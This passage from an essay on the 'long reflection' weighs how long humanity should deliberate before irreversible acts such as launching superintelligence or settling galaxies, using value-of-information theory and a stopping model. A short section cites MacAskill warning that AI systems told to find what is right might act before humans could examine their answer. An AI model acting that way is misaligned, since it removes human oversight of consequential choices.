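This comparison is between launching at once and never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while researchers make the system safer, the best delay in most of his cases is no more than a few years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily, because people don't need to wait long if safety improves quickly and gain little by waiting if it hardly improves. In a more detailed version, he has developers move quickly until they have a system to study, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. A delay of thousands of years would not benefit the people he is counting, because they would all die before the launch.

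There are good reasons to resist the 97 percent figure. The average would also improve if a launch killed 97 percent of humanity and gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Few people would accept that trade. Bostrom finds that people who value each extra year less as their lives grow longer should wait somewhat longer, but that alone doesn't address the unfairness of killing most people to benefit a few. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

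Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have the most reason to want an early launch, while the young and comfortable can be patient. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore justifies a shorter delay. A long reflection run mainly by healthy, well-paid philosophers could easily underestimate the harm of waiting, because they would suffer less of it than almost anyone.

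The two Bostrom papers reach nearly opposite practical conclusions because they consider the interests of different people. In 2003 Bostrom noted that someone concerned with existing people would have to balance safety against the chance that those people live long enough to benefit. The later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance and leaves future generations aside. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says that he had planned to cover them too, and that judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors.

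How a person-affecting view should treat the later generations of a reflection is less clear. If humanity settled the galaxy or built a superintelligence instead of waiting, different people would meet and have different children. Somebody born in year 5,000 of the reflection would probably never have existed without it, so beginning it did not make that person worse off. But once born, that person could gain from ending it early, and so could everyone else alive at the time. A society that cared only about its living members would therefore have a new reason to stop in every generation, even if earlier generations had hoped the reflection would continue. Herzen's objection doesn't depend on whether the reflection makes people worse off, because he minded people being used for somebody else's benefit, and that can be wrong even if they would not otherwise have been born.

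Stocker suggests that a reflection might last only if people lived long enough for most of them to see the end of it. On Bostrom's figures, with a constant annual death risk of 1 in 1,400, about half the people alive at the start would survive a 1,000-year reflection, but fewer than one in a thousand would survive 10,000 years. Longer lives would still reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom finds that effective treatments for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could make the best launch date considerably later. But Stocker has the same objection to this as to augmenting people's minds before the reflection.

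### Rival civilisations

Another civilisation might settle the galaxies while humanity is still deliberating. Bostrom acknowledged this in a 2003 footnote, writing that the larger the region one considers, the less certain it is that nobody else will have colonised parts of it first. *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare* (2021), by Hanson and three co-authors, describes "loud" or "grabby" aliens that spread quickly and visibly change the places they take. The paper suggests that such aliens would explain why humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe, since a species like ours could not arise later in space that others had already filled.

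As a simple example, suppose that distant rivals surround humanity, that everyone expands at nearly the speed of light, and that the two sides would meet 500 million light years from Earth if humanity set out now. Ignoring the expansion of space, each year of delay would bring the meeting point half a light year closer. Humanity would lose about 0.003 percent of the volume it could have settled if it waited 10,000 years, and 0.3 percent if it waited a million. These shares are about 15 times those lost to cosmic expansion, but the total is much smaller. Humanity could have had only about half a million galaxies in this case, so it would lose around 15 of them by waiting 10,000 years. Most of the 30,000 galaxies that expansion carries away in that time would have gone to the rivals anyway.

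A rival civilisation inside the Milky Way could take a much larger share. This risk is hard to rule out, but it seems a weak reason to rush. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, and ships close to the speed of light could cross it in about 100,000 years. A civilisation that started expanding a few million years ago would probably be here already, and it would be quite a coincidence if one started in the same 10,000 years as humanity's reflection.

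Humanity could not safely plan to wait until it saw another civilisation coming. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only when it had covered half the distance. If it travelled at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive almost as soon as astronomers could see it. A patient civilisation could also delay any activity visible from far away until the light from that activity could no longer reveal its expansion to anyone outside its territory.

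Whether a galaxy settled by aliens is lost depends on what they do with it and on whose lives count. If they filled it with happy and interesting lives, an impartial utilitarian would have little to regret, but someone who wanted human civilisation to flourish would still count it as lost. Ord also imagines that a civilisation which found other intelligent life might care less about expanding and turn to conversation and the exchange of ideas. A cruel rival would be a stronger reason to hurry, because it could not simply take the galaxies that humanity had reached first.

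## How the returns to reflection fall off

People give up something every year they wait, even in years when nobody learns anything. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the return to reflection, which is how much people can expect it to improve their eventual choice. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

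On this definition, a new argument has no return if it changes no choice. Suppose a philosopher finds a powerful objection to one theory of well-being, but that theory and all its rivals recommend settling the same galaxies in the same way. People would understand more but do nothing differently. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* applies the same principle to economic decisions, where information that cannot affect a choice has no instrumental value. Stocker asks why people in a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop. They might carry on because they enjoyed it, but that would be no reason to keep the restraint, since they could enjoy philosophy just as much after the ships had left.

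### A worked example

Suppose people must choose between two plans for the galaxy. The first plan is right if one moral view is true, and the second is right if a rival view is true. People have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in the first view and 0.4 in the second. Choosing the right plan is worth 1 and choosing the wrong one is worth 0. If they act at once, they will choose the first plan, which has an expected value of 0.6.

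They could also hold some inquiries first. Each inquiry might be a century of debate and has an 80 percent chance of favouring the true view, independently of the others. After one inquiry, people should follow its verdict even if it favours the view they thought less likely. The table gives the results for up to five inquiries, with the net value after subtracting 0.04 for each inquiry.

| Inquiries | Expected value | Gain from the last inquiry | Net value |
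|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | – | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.032 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.064 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.911 | 0.015 | 0.751 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.031 | 0.742 |

The gains from successive inquiries shrink overall, but the third gain is twice as large as the second. A second inquiry can change the choice only if the first favoured the initially less likely view and the second disagrees, which happens 16 percent of the time. The two verdicts then cancel out and people return to the initially more likely view, which raises their chance of being right from 0.4 to 0.6. The gain is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. A third inquiry matters whenever the first two disagree, which happens 32 percent of the time. The third verdict then raises the chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8, so the gain is 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064.

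People who stop as soon as the next inquiry would lower their net score will hold one inquiry and net 0.76. Those who commit to three will net 0.776, because the third inquiry more than makes up for the loss on the second. If they held the third only when the first two disagreed, they would net about 0.80, because they would be right just as often but hold only 2.32 inquiries on average.

Stopping at the first poor gain is safe in some other problems. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) studies people who estimate an unknown quantity and are penalized by the square of their error. In several standard cases, each inquiry helps less than the one before. If later inquiries also cost at least as much as earlier ones, people can find the best number of inquiries to plan by adding one at a time until the next would cost more than it gains.

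Suppose people want to know how heavily to weigh an animal's pain against a human's. If they start with about as much knowledge as one inquiry would provide, successive inquiries might cut the expected loss from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The gains would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and would not rise later. Stopping at the right time may therefore be easier for a question of degree than for a choice between two rival views.

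### When a little reflection is worth nothing

Inquiries into ethics may not be right as often as 80 percent of the time. If each were right only 55 percent of the time, one verdict for the second view in the example would raise people's credence in it from 0.4 to about 0.45, so they would still choose by the first view. A second such verdict would raise it to 0.499, and only a third would raise it above 0.5. Planning one or two inquiries would therefore gain nothing, while planning three would gain about 0.012.

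The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value (described in Chade and Schlee 2001, *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*). If more information is ever useful, its marginal value must therefore rise before it can fall. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, calculate this marginal value for people who are unsure which of two possibilities is true and learn from a steady stream of weak evidence. It starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls.

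A civilisation that had reflected for a century without changing any of its plans would have weak grounds for giving up, because it might still be in an early period when reflection yields little. But its situation would look much the same if its methods of inquiry were worthless.

Chade and Schlee illustrate exceptions to this result. If people start out undecided between two actions, even weak evidence can decide their choice. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, an inquiry of 55 percent reliability would be worth 0.05. Information can also be valuable from the start if it comes in rare but decisive pieces. In the example with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose an inquiry has a 1 percent chance of proving the second view if that view is true. The inquiry is worth 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, even though it will usually find nothing.

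*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) argues that the shape of the returns curve depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far an inquiry can be expected to move people's beliefs. If people always pick the most useful inquiry of a given size, the first bit of information is worth something and each further bit is worth no more than the one before. If they always get the least useful one, the first bit is almost always worth nothing. People who look for arguments that could settle a pending choice might therefore benefit early, while those who gather weak considerations on every subject could wait a long time to benefit.

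### Reasons to expect a decline

If the stakes are fixed, the returns must eventually fall. Nobody in the worked example can do better than 1, so after three inquiries at most 0.104 remains to be gained. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, show that when inquiries are independent and equally reliable, the value of one more eventually falls exponentially. Their proof excludes simple yes-or-no verdicts like the ones above, whose gains keep going up and down. But the overall pattern is similar, since after the first inquiry successive pairs add 0.096, 0.046 and 0.025.

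People will also tend to find the easy insights first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) looked for this pattern in science and industry, and found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the growth obtained from a given research effort halved about every 13 years.

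This is only an analogy for moral inquiry. Nobody can count moral insights the way engineers count transistors, and chips kept improving despite falling research productivity because companies hired more researchers. The figures also come from less than a century of data, so projecting the trend over several centuries would be rash for chips and even more so for ethics. If productivity kept halving every 13 years, it would fall by a factor of nearly nine million in 300 years.

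Shared errors are a more direct reason to expect a decline, because people who grew up in one culture and read the same books are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the inquiries in the worked example all share any error the first one makes half the time, and are independent the other half. Three inquiries would then be worth 0.848 instead of 0.896. With 0.04 subtracted for each inquiry, holding more than one would no longer be worthwhile. Even without that deduction, an unlimited number of inquiries would be worth only 0.90.

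Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a group of sources with shared errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and often a remarkably small number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for the case where every pair of judges has the same error correlation, ρ. The number of independent judges to which n of them are equivalent is

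n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ were 0.25, ten judges would be worth about three independent ones, and ten billion would be worth no more than four.

The formula is too simple to apply literally to MacAskill's 10 billion debaters, because some of them would be more alike than others. But it suggests that adding a second intellectual tradition with different blind spots could help more than adding another billion people trained in the first. Keeping traditions separate for a few centuries might help for the same reason, even if their members learned more slowly at first.

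### Late discoveries and better thinkers

So far the inquirers have known which views they were choosing between, but real reflection might have missed the right one. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares reflection to factorising a number hundreds of digits long. Somebody quickly finds the factors 2 and 7, searches for a century without finding another, and concludes that the rest cannot be broken down. A stranger then supplies a huge factor. But the stranger also hypnotises the searcher into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, so a late change of mind is not always an improvement.

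Another commenter replied that a number's factors don't depend on how people look for them, whereas the right answer about values may be whatever a good process of reflection produces. Even then, people could fail to think of something that the process would have led them to accept. Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, expects that late discoveries could come from infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in a universe with infinitely many beings, or from anthropics, which studies what people can infer from their own existence. Either could change which futures look dangerous.

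A long period without discoveries is some evidence that none remain, but the evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose that each century has the same unknown chance of producing an insight that overturns people's plans, and that at the start every value of that chance seems equally likely. After n centuries without such an insight, the chance of one in the next century is 1/(n + 2), which is about 3 percent after 30 centuries and 1 percent after 100. If an insight could change what happens to whole galaxies, a 1 percent chance of finding it may be well worth another century of reflection. Returns that depend on unknown insights could therefore fall much more slowly than Moscarini and Smith's exponential decline.

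The returns could also rise if people became better at thinking, as MacAskill hopes they will. In the worked example, a fourth inquiry adds 0.015 if it is as reliable as the first three, but 0.048 if the people conducting it have learned to be right 90 percent of the time. Improving people's thinking may therefore be a better use of a century than repeating the inquiry. But Moscarini and Smith find that, after enough inquiries, one more is worth less if all of them are more reliable, because the earlier ones have already settled more of the question.

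Ord's optimism rests on three thousand years of moral progress. In his comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he adds that conditions during that time were often terrible, and that the few people with the ability and freedom to think about such questions were mostly out of touch with one another. He argues that if humanity removes the traps where it could get stuck and then gives the process enough time, it should succeed.

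The record is fair evidence that the returns can stay above zero for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that they don't fall, because the number of people able to contribute has grown enormously over the same period. If a thousand times as many thinkers now produce ten times as much progress in a century, each contributes on average a hundredth of what their predecessors did. Nobody has measured how much the number of thinkers or the rate of progress has actually grown. A falling return per thinker might not matter much for Ord's purposes if thinkers are plentiful and taking another century loses almost nothing.

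### Whether a static society would think worse

Critics of the long reflection also fear that it could make people worse at thinking. In ordinary life, people suffer for some of their mistakes. A tribe with false beliefs about hunting goes hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. But a philosopher who misjudges what is good may never find out. If the restraint ended growth and competition, ideas might spread because they were pleasant to believe or because people shunned doubters. Without growth, one group could become richer only at another's expense, and people might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share.

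One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that thought is useful for dealing with the world only to the extent that something outside thought can correct it. Stocker doubts that philosophers do their best work cut off from the world. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last for all time, but he could not have written it without living through the war. Stocker also warns that the philosophers conducting the reflection might defend whatever their society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery.

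MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) suggests a partial remedy: let people move fairly freely between societies and see where they choose to live. Their choices would be better evidence than what they say in debates. But a society can be a pleasant place to live because it exploits its neighbours. MacAskill also considers limiting the population of any one country to stop it from dominating the others, but this could prevent people from moving to the places they like best.

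The best reply is that society need not become static, because the restraint, as Ord describes it, covers only a few radical technologies and choices. Builders, doctors and merchants would still face the consequences of their mistakes. Practical success is also a poor test of moral beliefs. Ancient Athenians fought wars and traded across the Mediterranean for generations without learning from either that slavery was wrong. Critics can answer that practical work trains people to follow an argument and admit a mistake, and that these habits carry over to ethics. That seems plausible, but ordinary engineering would preserve such habits even if no one settled another galaxy.

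The critics have a stronger case if the reflection is very long. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year would be about 400 million times larger after 1,000 years. If it needed energy in proportion to its size, this growth could not continue for 10,000 years within one solar system. Settling the galaxy would not solve the problem for long. At the same growth rate, an economy that already used all the Sun's energy would need 100 billion times as much in under 1,300 years, roughly one Sun's worth for each star in the Milky Way, but ships would need about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Any civilisation that lasts will eventually have to reason well without rapid growth, with or without a restraint.

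### Thinking faster

The returns to reflection depend on how much thinking people do and how good it is, while most of the losses from waiting depend on how many years pass. Galaxies drift out of reach and people die at the same rate however fast the philosophers work. If machines could do the thinking in a short time, humanity could get much of the benefit of a long reflection and lose very little by waiting.

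Stocker considers the possibility that computers could finish the deliberation in days. He cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10^36 operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. Bostrom allows 10^17 operations a second for a human mind. At that rate, 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would need about 3 × 10^38 operations, which the planet-sized computer could perform in less than a thousandth of a second.

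Even if thinking took very little time or effort, it would not be worth continuing forever. In the worked example with independent inquiries, the best number to plan for is 3 if each inquiry reduces the payoff by 0.04, 9 if each reduces it by 0.004, and 19 if each reduces it by 0.0004. Moscarini and Smith find more generally that, once this reduction is small enough, making it ten times smaller justifies roughly the same number of extra inquiries each time.

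Stocker doesn't think fast computers would save the long reflection. Humanity would first have to build the computer, and could set itself on the path to a dystopia while doing so. Even if the computer worked, a reflection lasting a few days would not be the long second stage that Ord's plan for humanity depends on. For deciding when to stop, the first objection is serious, because building the computer may be one of the irreversible acts that people wanted to think about beforehand. The second matters little, since a short reflection that gave the right answer would be good news.

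He also doubts that philosophy is pure computation, in which more thought by smarter minds is certain to produce better answers. If some moral knowledge comes from living under new arrangements and seeing how they turn out, a computer could suggest the arrangements in a second, but people would still need years to try them.

AI systems are also likely to share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI systems on about 1,000 items with known answers and found them equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At the panel's average correlation of about 0.39, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The test was much simpler than moral philosophy, and a more varied panel might do better. A million copies of the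 same system, however, could produce a million years of argument overnight and repeat one mistake throughout. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* worries that, in society as a whole, a few very productive AI systems could likewise crowd out the many people whose different blind spots now help them correct one another.

In 2018, MacAskill warned against telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. The warning applies even if people have solved the problem of controlling those systems. He objected that the instruction would not keep humanity's options open, because the inquiry would end and the systems would be free to act at the same moment, before anyone had examined the answer.

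Leaving the moral judgements to people, as he preferred, would give up much of the speed. If AI systems produced 10,000 years of philosophy in an afternoon, people would still need to understand it well enough to judge it. They could ask other AI systems to summarise the arguments and look for errors, but those systems might share the mistakes they were supposed to find.

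## Weighing further reflection against its cost

The simplest stopping rule is to reflect until the likely benefits of continuing no longer justify the time and effort. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) proposed this in *A Theory of Justice* as a "formal rule" for a person choosing a plan for their life. He argued that deliberation is an activity like any other, so people have to decide rationally how much of it to do. Somebody who follows the rule will often settle for a satisfactory plan, one that meets certain minimum conditions, rather than the best one. Rawls adds that, other things equal, rational plans leave our options open until we have a clear view of the relevant facts, advice that the long reflection extends to a whole civilisation.

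Rawls's deliberator gives up mainly time and effort by reflecting longer. A civilisation could easily spare the effort, but while it postponed irreversible acts, it would lose access to galaxies, risk a catastrophe and perhaps forgo much longer lives.

The burdens and benefits would also fall on different people. Rawls wanted people to plan their lives so that they could not complain at one time about what they had done at another. A long reflection might fail a similar test applied to generations even if its benefits far outweighed its burdens, which is roughly Herzen's complaint about the caryatids. Totals don't show how burdens and benefits are distributed, so anyone who shares the complaint would need a separate limit on how much to ask of each generation.

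People who apply the rule must also look more than one year ahead. In the earlier example of repeated inquiries, the second gained less than it cost, but the third more than made up for that loss.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that people who choose by expected value can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they decide. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If e is a possible result of an inquiry, a is an act and U(a) is the value of that act, the theorem is

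Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)],

where the sum runs over all the results and each maximum over all the acts. This extends the earlier inequality about developing land to inquiries that leave some uncertainty. The left side is again the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Whatever the result, people can still do what they would have done anyway, so the option of responding to it cannot make them worse off on average. They gain if there is any chance that the result will change their choice.

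If Good's theorem applied to a civilisation, only the cost of waiting could justify ending the reflection. But it applies only if people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and then act on what they have learned. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, explains that Good's proof covers evidence that people learn for certain, and extends it to evidence that only shifts their confidence. This extension matters here because philosophical arguments seldom prove their conclusions.

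The people who decide at the end must also want the same things as the people who chose to wait, and this condition is hard to meet over thousands of years. If a generation expected its descendants to learn every relevant fact but use that knowledge for purposes it detested, it would have no reason to want them better informed.

Good's result also assumes precise beliefs and desires. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, given the plausible theories of how such people should choose. Someone with imprecise beliefs might say only that a moral view has a probability between 20 and 70 percent. Most people are probably in this position about much of ethics, so they cannot assume that further inquiry will help, even if it is free.

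### What moral information is worth

Decision analysts had long calculated the value of learning facts, such as how many newspapers a vendor could sell that day. In his doctoral thesis, MacAskill applied the same method to moral questions. He used "moral information" to mean anything that should change a person's confidence in a moral claim, including arguments, intuitions and experiences.

One of his examples is a foundation that can use $2.25 billion either to save 1.5 million people from malaria or to spare a billion chickens from factory farms. Its director is 99 percent sure that sparing the chickens has no value. She gives a 1 percent chance to the view that sparing one chicken is worth a tenth as much as saving one person. On average the chickens then count for 1 million lives, so she should choose malaria. But if she could learn the truth first, she would have a 1 percent chance of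 finding that the chickens were worth 100 million lives, which is 98.5 million more than she would otherwise achieve. The information is worth

0.01 × 98.5 million = 985,000 lives.

If her budget is fixed, she should be willing to give up nearly 40 percent of it to find out how to spend the rest. By similar reasoning, MacAskill calculated that a student torn between helping her family and helping distant strangers should be willing to spend 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics. He didn't advise her to do so. Both figures are the most that perfect knowledge would be worth, and the student might learn what she needed in much less time.

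His calculation about extinction comes closest to the long reflection. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that creating new people is bad and 20 percent sure that it is equally good. If humanity would otherwise produce another 2 × 10^14 people, this person should think its extinction would be good. But suppose 300 years of research would settle the question. Waiting would add about 30 billion people, and the 80 percent chance that this is bad makes the expected loss 2.4 × 10^10. Waiting would also preserve a 20 percent chance of 2 × 10^14 good lives, which is worth 4 × 10^13, more than 1,600 times as much.

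MacAskill conceded that no amount of research would produce certainty. He suggested that people could estimate the value of imperfect information by looking at how often past study had changed their views and how much it had improved their decisions. People conducting a long reflection could keep such a record, though they would find it much easier to count their changes of mind than to tell which ones were improvements.

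MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord later reworked the argument in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The argument assumes that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the values the theories assign to an act, weighted by how likely each theory is to be correct. Russell's *The Value of Normative Information* (2021) shows that the argument does not extend to every kind of uncertainty about how to choose.

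In Russell's example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or give it up for a fair coin toss that might win her a mug worth 96. The gamble is worth 48 by ordinary expected value and 24 by a risk-averse theory that squares the chance of winning. Rita thinks each theory is equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her which one is. Once she has the oracle's answer, she will gamble if the ordinary theory is correct and keep the sticker if the risk-averse theory is.

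| | Ordinary expected value | Risk-averse theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Asking is not the best option on either theory, and it ranks last on the average of the two. Good's theorem does not help Rita, since it applies only to people who are certain they will keep maximising expected value.

As a remedy, Russell considers counting each theory's valuation only for the case in which that theory is correct. Asking is then worth (48 + 32) ÷ 2 = 40, more than either alternative. But anyone who always values moral and other normative information this way, and thinks that risk aversion might be rational, will sometimes have to refuse free information about the world. Russell describes a man who should turn down a bet but would accept it after seeing how a coin had landed, whether heads or tails,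 so he does better not to look.

This is awkward for a reflection that includes science as well as philosophy, as Ord's does. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and does not say which kind of information should take priority. But the conflict depends on doubt about how to treat risk, so it does not arise for people who agree to maximise expected value and are unsure only about what is valuable, such as how much a chicken's life matters. Most of the questions that MacAskill and Ord want to leave open are about what is valuable, so the argument for moral information still applies to much of the long reflection.

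### A model of when to stop

The following model is an original illustration, not taken from MacAskill, Ord or anyone else. All its figures are invented except the loss to cosmic expansion. It multiplies three things: the share of resources still within reach in year T, the chance of surviving until then, and the quality of the choice that people would make. Quality is a fraction of the best possible. It starts at 0.2, and the remaining shortfall of 0.8 shrinks exponentially, falling to about 37 percent of its previous size every 1,000 years. The value of ending the reflection in year T is

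V(T) = e^(−(c + h)T) × Q(T), with Q(T) = 1 − 0.8e^(−T/1,000).

Here c is the yearly loss to cosmic expansion, 2 × 10^−10, and h is the hazard rate. A catastrophe leaves nothing of value. As before, h includes only the extra danger of waiting.

One more year raises quality by about Q′(T), the slope of the quality curve, and loses a fraction c + h of everything. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the percentage gain exceeds the percentage loss, so the best time to stop is when

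Q′(T) ÷ Q(T) = c + h.

For this curve, the solution is

T = 1,000 × ln(0.8 × (1 + 1 ÷ (1,000(c + h)))).

The table also gives results for a slower curve, in which the shortfall is 0.8 ÷ (1 + T/1,000). Both curves start at 0.2 and improve at the same rate in the first year, but the slower one leaves more to learn later.

| Hazard rate | Best year to stop, exponential curve | Value | Best year to stop, slow curve | Value |
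|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,200 | over 0.999 | 2 million | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6,700 | 0.99 | 27,700 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,400 | 0.95 | 8,400 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,200 | 0.73 | 2,300 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 470 | 0.31 | 380 | 0.29 |

With no hazard, people on the exponential curve wait 15,200 years, because waiting loses so little to cosmic expansion that even a tiny improvement outweighs the loss. By then the shortfall is about two parts in 10 million. The last few thousand years add hardly anything, and stopping after 10,000 years, MacAskill's original figure, would lose less than 0.004 percent of the total.

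The same 10,000 years would be far too long in a dangerous world. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, waiting that long would be worth 0.37, about half the value of stopping after 2,200 years. At 1 in 1,000, humanity would almost certainly be gone by then, and acting at once, which is worth 0.2, would have been much better. On the exponential curve, each tenfold rise in the hazard rate shortens the best wait by roughly 2,000 years.

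If the hazard rate is 0.4 percent a year or more, the reflection shouldn't begin. The first year raises quality by 0.0008, which is 0.4 percent of the initial 0.2, and later years bring smaller percentage gains. Ord's one-in-six risk for this century is about 0.18 percent a year, which is below that limit. On the exponential curve, this rate would allow a wait of only about 210 years, even if acting would remove all of that risk.

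The shape of the curve matters a great deal when the world is safe. After 15,200 years on the slow curve, people would still be about 5 percent short of the best choice, and it would be worth reflecting for nearly 2 million more years to narrow that gap. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, the shape matters very little because people have to stop before the curves have moved far apart.

Knowing the hazard rate is more important than knowing how the returns fall off. If there is no hazard, people who are unsure which curve is right do better to risk waiting too long than stopping too early. Waiting 2 million years on the exponential curve loses only about 0.04 percent, while stopping after 15,200 years on the slow curve loses nearly 5 percent. But an unnoticed annual risk of one in a million would give a 2-million-year reflection an 86 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

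The answers also change if the hazard rate isn't constant. Suppose it starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by a tenth every century, as in Ord's example. On the exponential curve, the best wait is then about 15,100 years, almost the same as with no hazard. The hazard rate falls slightly faster than the returns to reflection, so until then people have more to gain than to lose by continuing. This favours Ord's plan to keep reducing the risk, provided that people have good reason to expect the decline to continue.

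The best length of reflection also depends on the kind of hazard. The risk that an impatient group will break away and act on what everyone has learned by then is no reason to plan a shorter reflection. Such a group would be doing early what the others might have chosen to do anyway, and with better knowledge than people had at the start. Planning a longer reflection therefore loses nothing if it ends this way, though it could if the group that broke away were cruel or reckless.

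Faster thinking can shorten the reflection. If the shortfall shrank in 10 years as much as it does here in 1,000, the best wait at a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 67 years. If the same reduction took 100,000 years, people would gain too little each year to justify starting. A short reflection could therefore result from either very fast or very slow progress.

The percentage test can mislead people if reflection is slow to produce anything. Suppose nothing improves for the first 1,000 years, and quality then follows the exponential curve. The gain in year 1 is zero, so people applying the test would stop immediately. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, however, they should wait about 3,200 years, for a value of 0.66. At 1 in 1,000, the same plan would be worth 0.11, and they should act at once. Here people have to compare the total value of waiting with the value of acting, and they need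 some reason to believe the improvement will eventually come.

### Measuring quality across moral views

The model measures quality on a single scale, but moral views may not share one. A hedonist might want a galaxy full of beings in constant bliss, while somebody who values knowledge and art might consider that galaxy almost worthless. MacAskill acknowledges the problem in a passage quoted in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*. Some theories only rank options, and others measure value in units that nobody knows how to compare. In either case, people cannot calculate an expected value.

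The choice of scale can greatly change the stopping date. Suppose people are 90 percent confident in one view and 10 percent confident in a rival. Each view's favourite plan is worth 1 according to that view and 0 according to the other, and the units are equal. People who act now should follow the likelier view, which gives an expected value of 0.9. With perfect moral knowledge they would expect 1. The starting quality is therefore 0.9, and at a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 they should stop after about 95 years.

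Now suppose that one unit on the unlikely view is worth 20 on the other. People who act now should follow the unlikely view, with an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2. With perfect knowledge they would expect 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, so the starting quality is 2 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.69. They should reflect for about 1,200 years, which is about 1,100 years longer than before the change of scale, even though their confidence in each view is the same.

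In his thesis, MacAskill suggests rescaling such theories so that their valuations have the same variance, meaning they are equally spread out. In this example, that would restore the equal units and the 95-year answer. Rescaling gives each view similar influence, which seems fair when nothing is known about their relative stakes. But it also assumes that no view has much more at stake than the others, and whether that is true is one of the things people might hope to learn.

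For theories that only rank options, MacAskill favours the Borda Rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option it beats. Each view's points would be weighted by people's confidence in it. Suppose people are 60 percent confident in a view that prefers acting now to waiting and 40 percent confident in one that prefers waiting. Acting now wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If waiting is split into waits of 1,000 and 2,000 years, and both views prefer the shorter wait, the result reverses: acting now gets 1.2 points and waiting 1,000 years gets 1.4. Since a wait can be split into any number of dates, people would need a principled way to count them before using this method to choose when to stop.

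Even people who shared a scale could disagree about the starting quality. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 on the exponential curve, a starting quality of 0.2 justifies 2,200 years of reflection, 0.5 justifies about 1,700, and anything above about 0.91 justifies none. MacAskill's thesis implies a low starting quality, since he thought there was almost no chance of getting close to the best possible future if nobody ever discovered the true moral theory. Someone who expects a safe and prosperous society to do fairly well by default would choose a much higher one.

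To estimate the figure, people must compare the choice they would make now with the best choice, which they are still trying to find. Those who expect their own values to win also have an interest in claiming that little remains to be learned. Past self-assessments are not reassuring. Aristotle, for example, would presumably have rated his society's view of slavery much too highly. But that judgment relies on present-day values, so it assumes that the later view is better.

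Someone who fears bad futures might start with a negative figure. If acting now would on average produce a future as bad as the best one is good, quality starts at −1. If quality then rises towards 1 at the same exponential pace, and extinction counts as zero, this person should wait nearly 1,400 years at a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 470 for somebody who starts at 0.2. They should not act in the first 690 years or so, however high the hazard rate, because until then they would expect acting to do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that the danger is extinction. If a breakdown would instead lead to an uncontrolled and miserable future, the case for waiting this long would be much weaker.

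A model like this one, then, is better used to find where people disagree than to set an exact date for stopping. Two people who want to stop at very different times can use it to see whether they differ about the danger, the pace of learning or how badly humanity would choose today. They would still have to decide how much time to spend estimating these figures, which is a small version of the same problem.

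### When every later date is better

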